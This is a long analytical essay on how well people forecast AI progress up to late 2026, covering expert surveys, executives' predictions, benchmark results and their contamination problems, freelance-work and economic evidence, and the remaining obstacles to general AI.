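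Researchers surveyed in 2022 underestimated the pace of progress. Nine milestones came earlier than they predicted, eight of them outside the 90% interval, and none came late. Some had already been reached before the survey. For example, a program beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 expected this in 2027. Within three months of the survey, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

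Alexander suspects that people pick a wait that sounds right for a task's difficulty and give the same answer whenever they are asked, so that a task of medium difficulty is always five to ten years away. In the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. The researchers in 2016 looked prescient partly because the usual wait happened to be correct that time.

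In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was that AI would take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. A survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the year o1 came out, gave a date of about 2054, four years later than the first. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than two years after the second survey.

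The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual order. They twice predicted that the video game *Angry Birds* would be the first task mastered or one of the first, but AI still hadn't mastered it in 2023. This is a reason to doubt any forecast based on ranking obstacles by difficulty, including James Betker's schedule.

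### Forecasts from the last weeks of 2024

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI test scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that most of the median forecasts were good. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The only bad miss was on a test of hacking skill, where forecasters underestimated the score by 20 points.

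These respondents mostly expected AGI soon, so they weren't typical. o3's recent score of 24% also strongly influenced the median FrontierMath forecast. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who responded before o3 was announced.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, answered the survey on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced. Cotra's forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and far too low on revenue. Cotra expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $17 billion in December 2025, but the actual figure was $30.5 billion. Part of that gap may come from a 2024 revenue figure that was too low.

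It was possible to expect too much of AI in 2025, at least on benchmarks, but this was harder in 2026. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with a 50% success rate. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) acknowledges that this forecast already looked too cautious by early March.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months

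In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Most of the forecasts date from 2025, so they test how well people understood the pace of progress once reasoning models were out. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

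Todd also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be taking in $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario many people thought wildly aggressive, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high, though.

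He gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the faster trend and the older one, but the faster one continued. He also took low scores as a sign that a test was far from being solved. When scores double at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a test on which AI scores almost nothing may be only a few doublings from being solved.

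Forecasts about mathematics were the worst. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report from the panel on which Todd made his formal forecasts, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. A solution in 2026 doesn't refute that forecast, but the forecast suggests that few of the experts expected one so soon. Todd had given a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

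### The company heads

Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. That is a kind verdict, and some of their best-known predictions did worse:

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 2023 | Something much like AGI in two to three years | In January 2026 Amodei still put "powerful AI" at least a year or two away |
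| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | False in September 2025 |

The last two verdicts come from the forum post *2025 in AI predictions*, which hedges the one on Musk because AI was far ahead of people at some things and far behind at others. I think "false" is fair, because being ahead in only some subjects doesn't make AI smarter than any single human. In 2025, Musk said superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". By June 2026, he was predicting that AI would be smarter than humans in every way in a year or two, according to NDTV's *AI Is Already "Smarter" Than Humans In Some Ways*. A commenter on Todd's earlier essay, *The case for AGI by 2030*, noted that Musk had also said every year since 2015 that self-driving cars were about a year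 away, and suspected Amodei of the same habit.

Another forum post, *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, argues that Amodei's claim about code failed because the models weren't good enough and because, even if they had been, six months is too short for programmers everywhere to change how they work. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. That fits Todd's rule if Amodei meant companies like his own, but not if he meant all code.

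Other predictions are worded too loosely to be proved wrong. Fortune (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026", which would be hard to refute even if AGI came later. *2023 in AI predictions* records Musk's claim in late 2023 that in less than three years AI would write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, "or discover new physics, invent new technology". The three years are up, but it isn't clear whether achieving one item on the list would make the prediction correct.

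*2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions it had collected about 2025 overestimated AI. It also notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI, which may explain why its result seems to contradict Todd's. The tournaments asked everyone the same questions, including people who expected very little, so they are better evidence about which side was surprised.

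### Scores, jobs and AGI dates

Forecasters underestimated AI revenue and, slightly, how much work people would do with AI's help. Most expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI's effects on GDP and employment would still be small.

The company heads expected more. In May 2026 Sam Altman said he had thought AI would have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". Amodei, who had warned that half of white-collar jobs were at risk, now said that if AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10% and get ten times as much done. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* notes that both companies were about to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to be skeptical of their new statements as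 well as their old ones. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the claim that AI would improve very fast, which was right, from the claim that it would transform the world, which had not yet come true.

In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans better than people and radiology would no longer be a profession. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation, from June 2026, of why he was wrong. Cheaper reading led hospitals to do more scans, and he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked people and only read scans all day. AI is now taking over that task, with about a hundred approved systems, but most radiologists also do other work.

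Most forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be scored yet, including those from the tournament. In Rose Hadshar's write-up with the tournament's organisers, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The AI experts gave 9%, though only five of them answered. For passing a four-part test much like the Metaculus ones, the superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions may not help much in judging these forecasts, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between that accuracy and people's views on long-term risks.

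### What the surprises are evidence for

If AI improves faster than expected on tests relevant to AGI, it should also reach AGI sooner than expected, which supports the claim that AGI was near in 2024. The claim that AGI had already been largely achieved depends on how capable AI was at the end of 2024, which later progress can't change. Fast progress since then may even count slightly against that claim. o3's score of 24% on FrontierMath was remarkable at the time, but the 94% reached in September 2026 shows how much of the test o3 still couldn't do.

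The tournament gives some idea of how strong this support is. For each of the four AI results, the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. Multiplied together, the four ratios favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But two of the results are about mathematics, and all four depended on the same few advances in language models, so the proper figure is much lower, perhaps not far above the ratio for a single result. The experts also gave AGI only a 9% chance by 2030, so even someone who trusted them completely would have thought it unlikely. Both groups' probabilities for the four results were too low, so anyone who expected still faster progress deserves more credit than either group.

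A forecaster can also get the speed of progress right but misjudge what a score means. Hinton mistook skill at one task for skill at a job. Todd instead read too little into high scores. He thought AI might master hard problems with known answers and still be far from new insights, but the proofs came within months. A commenter on *2023 in AI predictions* made a more careful prediction that, without a major breakthrough, AI would not win Olympiad gold after practising on only about as many problems as a human contestant sees. AI reached the gold standard in 2025, but with vastly more practice, so the prediction still stands.

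## What test scores and paid work show

Hinton's mistake about radiology is easy to repeat, because most of the evidence about AI at the end of 2024 comes from tests of particular skills. These are the results that people cite most, along with an index of paid work that came later:

| Test | What the system has to do | End of 2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Work out the rule behind a grid puzzle | 87.5% | 98.5% |
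| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with several rules at once | About 4% (a later estimate) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn an unfamiliar game without instructions | Did not exist | 100% |
| FrontierMath | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 25% | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in software | 72% | About 81% in February 2026, when OpenAI gave up on the test |
| Five-minute Turing test | Pass for human more often than a real person does | 56% | 73% |
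| Remote Labor Index | Complete paid freelance projects | Did not exist; 2.5% in October 2025 | 41.3% |

### What the tests measure

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then has two attempts to apply that rule to a new grid, and an attempt counts only if every cell is correct. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), developers scaled up base LLMs more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score by any method was still only about 34%.

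In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, which scored 75.7% when it generated 6 samples for each puzzle and 87.5% when it generated 1,024. People had solved such puzzles for about $5 each. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, and ARC Prize's estimates of the cost with 6 samples have ranged from $26 to $200 a puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead of puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game has at least six levels, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter. The leading models scored below 1% in March 2026, but in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup and 99.9% under another.

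In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while in the other it keeps its private reasoning from move to move and software condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's software and 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and its history condensed. It estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

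The higher score is the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their plan after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software made for the benchmark. When Astra kept its reasoning, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could finish the games. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard setup.

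FrontierMath consists of original problems that mathematicians wrote and checked. A typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for o3 in December 2024. According to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*, three Fields Medal winners and an Olympiad expert had said that year that they expected the hardest problems to remain too difficult for AI for several years. The best score reached 94% less than two years later.

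SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs reported in open-source projects. Each project's own tests check the model's changes to the code. OpenAI announced a score of about 72% for o3, which suggested the ability of a good junior programmer. But in February 2026 the company said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, which inflated scores, while many of the tests that OpenAI checked wrongly failed correct solutions.

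The Turing test needs no special knowledge. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges exchange messages with a person and a program for five minutes and then say which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36% when it wasn't. With the persona, they chose Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, 56% of the time, about as often as they chose the real people. So a 2024 model arguably passed this version of the test.

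That is weak evidence of general ability, though. GPT-4o, which had no persona, got 21%. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, got 23%, and nobody thinks ELIZA was more capable.

### From scores to general ability

People who cite these scores as evidence of AGI seldom spell out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The model scores as well as capable people on many different tests.
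2. When a person gets such scores, it is usually because they have the ability that the test is meant to measure.
3. The same is true of the model.
4. Together, the tests are a fair sample of the cognitive tasks that people do.
5. So the model has roughly human-level ability across cognitive tasks.

By the end of 2024, the first premise was true of o3 for a good number of tests, and few people would dispute the second. Critics question whether a score means the same thing for a model as for a person, and whether the tests are a fair sample.

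Developers can train a model for a particular test. OpenAI, for example, trained the o3 preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since those puzzles exist to teach the format, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training and couldn't say how much it had helped.

This kind of training has since become more powerful. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the model has practised so many variations that the private test questions, though new to it, closely resemble puzzles it has practised.

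Leaked questions are a simpler problem. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model still used the benchmark's colour code, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. It had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI data. ARC Prize (2025) couldn't tell whether that exposure was deliberate or how much of the score it explained.

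FrontierMath looked like a worse case. OpenAI had paid for it, and Epoch AI needed the company's permission to say so. Permission came only just before the o3 announcement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* admits. OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions, but Epoch AI kept some back, so the scores can be compared:

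| GPT-5.4 Pro | Material OpenAI had | Material Epoch AI held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems | 52% | 42% |
| Hardest problems | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained on the answers, the left-hand column should be higher in both rows. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that it isn't, and that neither difference is statistically significant. This makes cheating a poor explanation of the later scores, though it doesn't rule out cheating for o3, which is a different model. Mistakes in the test may have mattered more. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so o3's 25% and the 94% of September 2026 aren't strictly comparable.

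A safer test uses questions that nobody has answered. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 open problems from a list of 652 and gave five AI systems $300 worth of computing for each problem. A system had to produce a proof or disproof that software could check. Astra did best by this measure, solving two problems, or 3%. Epoch AI reports that people and AI have since solved 17 of the 68. Solving two is remarkable, since no mathematician had solved any of them. But 3% is far below 94%, so a model can solve nearly all the hard problems on an exam with known answers and still fail at most research problems.

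A system can also pass a test by a method that works only on that test. In 2020 the best entry in the first ARC-AGI contest solved 20% of the private puzzles, but the teams together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs. By the end of 2024, a combination of cheap contest entries could score 81%, more than o3 scored at its cheaper setting. Nobody suggested that the combination was close to AGI.

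The comparison shows that the score alone is weak evidence of general ability, but it doesn't show that o3 used a similar trick. The contest entries could only solve grid puzzles. o3 could also write software and do mathematics, so the same score was better evidence of general ability for o3.

### What benchmarks leave out

The objection to the fourth premise is the hardest to answer. Skills that are easy to score improve fastest, so the tests that exist at any time are a biased sample that makes AI look more capable than it is.

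This matters especially for forecasters who first estimate when AI will master a hard benchmark, such as one on AI research, and then estimate how long it will take to close each gap between that benchmark and the real job. These gaps include longer projects, vaguer feedback and larger bodies of code. If forecasters base their estimates for the gaps on how fast benchmark scores have risen, those estimates will probably be too short, because the gaps are the parts of the job that people couldn't easily turn into benchmarks.

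In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could beat a professional programmer in a coding contest and still be unable to do that programmer's job for an hour without help. What it lacked was hard to name, but it treated messy situations like exam questions and guessed what the user wanted when a colleague would have asked.

However, researchers keep building benchmarks for weaknesses that had gone unmeasured. Exploring an unfamiliar game was one such weakness until ARC-AGI-3 measured it, and models then improved very quickly. This suggests that an unmeasured weakness isn't necessarily a deep one. It also fits the objection, since the progress came once there was a benchmark to aim at.

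### How o3 fell from one ARC-AGI to the next

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after o3's success. The format was the same, but a puzzle might need several rules that affect one another, or a symbol whose meaning the grid itself defines. The results for people and for o3 were very different:

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 64% | 60% |
| o3 preview, cheaper setting | 76% | About 4% (estimate) |
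| Released o3, medium setting | 53% | 3% |

ARC Prize (2025) reported the human figures and estimated that the preview might reach 15–20% at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the figures for the released version. That version was a different model with less computing power per question and no direct training on the puzzles, so the drop from 76% to 53% has several possible causes.

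The drop to 3% matters most. The preview had beaten the average person on the old puzzles, then failed almost completely on new ones that the average person found only slightly harder. No human test-taker would do that. o3's ability was therefore not quite the one people use on these puzzles, so the third premise was false in this case.

However, the size of the fall exaggerates the gap. ARC Prize had removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and it wrote new ones after studying what reasoning models got wrong. If a system can solve 90% of the puzzles that people find easy, a designer who knows its weaknesses can fill a test with the other 10%, and the system will score close to zero. Such a test shows that the system has weaknesses but not how common they are.

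People also needed longer for the new puzzles. ARC Prize has put the average time at 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2, although the average in its own human trials was 2.7 minutes (about 160 seconds). The 64% comes from a public set that is generally easier than the private set used to test o3.

Some of o3's difficulty with ARC-AGI-2 may have been with perception rather than reasoning. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, anokas doubled every row and column of a puzzle that o1-mini, a smaller model, could solve. The rule hadn't changed, and a person would hardly notice the difference, but o1-mini consistently failed. An LLM reads a grid as a long string of digits and easily loses track of where each digit belongs in the grid. ARC-AGI-2 generally uses larger grids, which may have made its puzzles harder for o3 to read.

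### What the recovery changes

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 by December 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

In the spring of 2025, o3's 3% score reasonably suggested that reasoning models couldn't combine rules in new ways. That conclusion still holds for o3, but within about a year it was wrong about what such models could become, or at least much harder to defend. The remaining doubt comes from ARC Prize's suspicion that the training data for developers' models included a great deal of ARC-like material by then.

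ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence because its format was new, and the leading models' scores recovered there too. A system first passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 after five years, on ARC-AGI-2 after no more than fifteen months, and on ARC-AGI-3 after less than six months. Chollet has proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, the shrinking delay matters more than any one score.

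Newer models still show the same kind of drop between tests that o3 did. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The setup may explain some of this drop, though it only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A high score on one test still doesn't reliably predict a high score on the next, and it is also hard to tell from a low score how long models will keep failing.

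The fall still counts against the view that AGI existed by 2024, whatever GPT-6.2 can do. But anyone who inferred from it that AGI was decades away was relying on a weakness that turned out to be short-lived.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Researchers can still write the kind of task Chollet has in mind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of the question.

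The difference suggests that errors are scattered. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions, repeating them would leave its score at 97%. If it had a 3% chance of getting a question wrong on each attempt, it would get, for example, five attempts in a row right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). This supports the complaint that nobody can predict where an LLM will make mistakes.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the model reason for longer helped far less there than with text. This fits what happened to o1-mini with the enlarged grid. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and miss its worst. The exam is also biased, because its questions were developed from known failures, and a person would also make occasional mistakes on 544 questions. But these were the best models of late 2026, and those of 2024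 would presumably have done worse.

### Paid projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

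In Anthropic's comparison, Astra succeeded at only about 21% of freelance projects, even though it plays unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people. The freelance result is more relevant for anyone who defines AGI by economically valuable work.

The index has no results from 2024, but o1 and o3 are very unlikely to have done better than the best agent of October 2025. On this evidence, the systems of 2024 could do almost no freelance projects from start to finish, even while o3 was setting records on benchmarks.

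The index is strict, because a project that is nearly good enough counts as a failure. It also leaves out jobs that depend on knowing a company and its people, which are probably harder for AI, so the 41.3% isn't the share of all work that AI can do.

### Revenue, output and jobs

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times what it had been a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, because companies rarely keep paying for something that doesn't help them. It is weaker evidence of AGI, because companies also pay for useful tools that aren't generally intelligent, such as spreadsheets.

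AI's effect on the whole economy is small. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. Both figures measure spending on AI and the paper wealth it has created, and they would look the same for a while even if the data centres turned out to be useless. The relevant measure is the productivity gain from using AI, and Furman finds the signs of that "debatable and not large".

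A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found a larger change in employment. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The number of white-collar jobs has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the study lists AI as a possible cause.

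AI probably didn't start this decline, which began in April 2023, one month after the release of GPT-4, when hardly any employer had reorganised around it. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic are at least as plausible as explanations for the first year or two. AI may well explain more of the later decline, but a company can hire fewer people because AI helps each one get more done, even if AI can't do a whole job.

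### Why AI had so little effect in 2024

Anyone who thinks AGI existed by the end of 2024 has to explain why it made so little difference to output or employment. The usual answer is that adoption is slow because companies have to buy the software, work out what it is good for, and change how people work. By the end of that year, o1 had been available for three months and the public couldn't use o3 at all, so the economic figures for 2024 almost entirely reflect older models. Even a year later, only about 7% of ChatGPT's free users had tried its "thinking" mode, according to a figure from Altman quoted in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Chollet and colleagues expected the technology of 2025 to take another five to ten years to spread, even within businesses.

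The other explanation is that the models weren't good enough. The Remote Labor Index helps to separate the two explanations because it measures whether agents produce acceptable work on the projects they are given, which doesn't depend on how quickly companies adopt AI. If the models of 2024 had been able to do people's jobs and companies had merely been slow to notice, agents should have done well on the index a year later, but the best of them failed 97.5% of the time. Anthropic's revenue also suggests that many customers adopt AI quickly once it is good enough for them.

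Limited ability can look like slow adoption from outside. Suppose a client gives every project to an AI first, checks the result, and pays a professional when it isn't good enough. Let p be the share of projects that the AI gets right and c the cost of checking, as a fraction of the professional's fee. Leaving aside the price of the AI, the client pays c + (1 − p) instead of 1, so

saving = p − c

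If checking costs a tenth of the fee, an AI that succeeds 2.5% of the time makes projects 7.5% more expensive on average, so a sensible client won't use it. At a 41.3% success rate, the client saves about 31%. Companies that didn't use AI agents for whole projects in 2024 were therefore probably right, but any that still don't at the end of 2026 may just be slow to adopt them.

This means slow adoption played a smaller part in 2024. But the index counts only finished projects, while most people used AI for help with parts of their work. The models of 2024 could probably have done more of that kind of work than companies asked of them.

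## What became of the obstacles named in 2024

The agents tested on freelance projects in 2025 failed 97.5% of them, and people had been arguing for years about what AI lacked. Around 2024, critics and builders of AI named much the same obstacles: multi-step reasoning, original discovery, long tasks, reliability, learning on the job, sample efficiency, and perception and physical skill. There is plenty of evidence on the first few, much less on learning, and very little on robots.

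### Multi-step reasoning

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post, defined general reasoning as the ability to think carefully, step by step, in unfamiliar situations. Its author wasn't sure that LLMs could do this, but argued that if they couldn't, AGI was at least one major breakthrough away, since an AI that couldn't schedule a meeting would be unlikely to manage a coup.

The author cited three kinds of test on which LLMs did badly: planning trips and meetings, the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and "block world" problems, which ask for a plan to rearrange coloured blocks. Larger models did better at the block world problems, but even their scores fell to almost nothing when researchers disguised the problems by changing the words.

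Some of this evidence was poor. The disguised problems had one object "feasting" another, or used random strings of letters that would baffle most people. One trip problem asked for 5 days in Bucharest, 4 in London and 7 in Reykjavik on a 14-day trip, which is possible only if each travel day counts for both cities.

The AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had a simpler explanation for the failures. Small errors add up over many steps, as in Todd's 20-step example, so a model can fail a long task even if it reasons well between errors. If so, larger and more accurate models would fix the problem.

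Four months later the author added a correction. The preview of o1 had done much better on the block problems, disguised or not, and the author thought this should considerably raise people's confidence that LLMs can reason generally. In the post, the author had given LLMs on their own a 10% chance of reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-1 before hybrid systems did. That December, o3's more expensive run scored 87.5%.

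Models still plan badly at times. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on newly invented text games. In one, an agent worked out which rooms of a haunted inn were safe for which guests but didn't think ahead and left a later guest with nowhere to stay. That is a much smaller failing than the one the author had in mind.

### Original discovery

Benson-Tilsen doubted that LLMs could originate ideas, and Chollet thought that even much larger ones would never do the work of an AI researcher. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gave a 65% chance that LLMs with good tools would eventually do original AI research, but declined to bet on it. A commenter found LLMs great at retrieving ideas and terrible at suggesting them.

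OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, or roughly 100 years of combined running time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with extensive help from AI, that needs no outside force.

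Alpöge and Claude also proved the Riemann hypothesis that month. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, specifies where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with Claude as its author, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that stretches, turns or squashes a space. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear operator maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space likewise maps some closed subspace, other than the origin and the whole space, into itself. Claude constructed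 an operator that doesn't. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), an unreleased model found the argument and researchers then confirmed it.

This last result is the hardest to explain as copying, because somebody has to invent a counterexample and no one disputes whose idea this one was. The other two proofs are at least as famous, but one was joint work with a mathematician and the other may have begun with a human idea. In all three cases, people had chosen the question decades earlier and software could check the answer.

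### Judging research

A researcher also has to decide what is worth working on, and models are much worse at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs, luck could easily move a score by five points in either direction. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) repeated the test in November and found that two newer models scored about 50% and one scored lower.

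METR found the same weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the designs of recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models of a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

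*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) points the other way. Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts chose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and the same coding agent ran them all. Opus used its computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task. Feedback may explain the difference, since a model choosing experiments can see the result of one before it picks the next, while a model comparing two proposals has no results to go on. The mathematical proofs had even better feedback, because thousands of agents can fail harmlessly if a checker identifies the one that succeeds.

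People who expect AI to automate its own development soon also take this weakness seriously. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that "research taste" was the limit they discussed most in November 2026. They say laboratories still need people mainly because people have better ideas about what to try.

### Long tasks

In 2023 many people hoped that programs such as AutoGPT, which let an LLM give itself instructions in a loop, would turn LLMs into useful agents. The results were disappointing, and Betker listed staying coherent over long periods among the parts of AGI still to come.

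METR's time horizon is the standard measure of this ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

1. METR collects tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity that software can score. There are now 228.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
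3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures difficulty. A model with a horizon of two hours doesn't work for two hours, and usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person. It also doesn't have an even chance on each of them. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

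Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's values for the older models here, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives them for the newer ones:

| Model | Released | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
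| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
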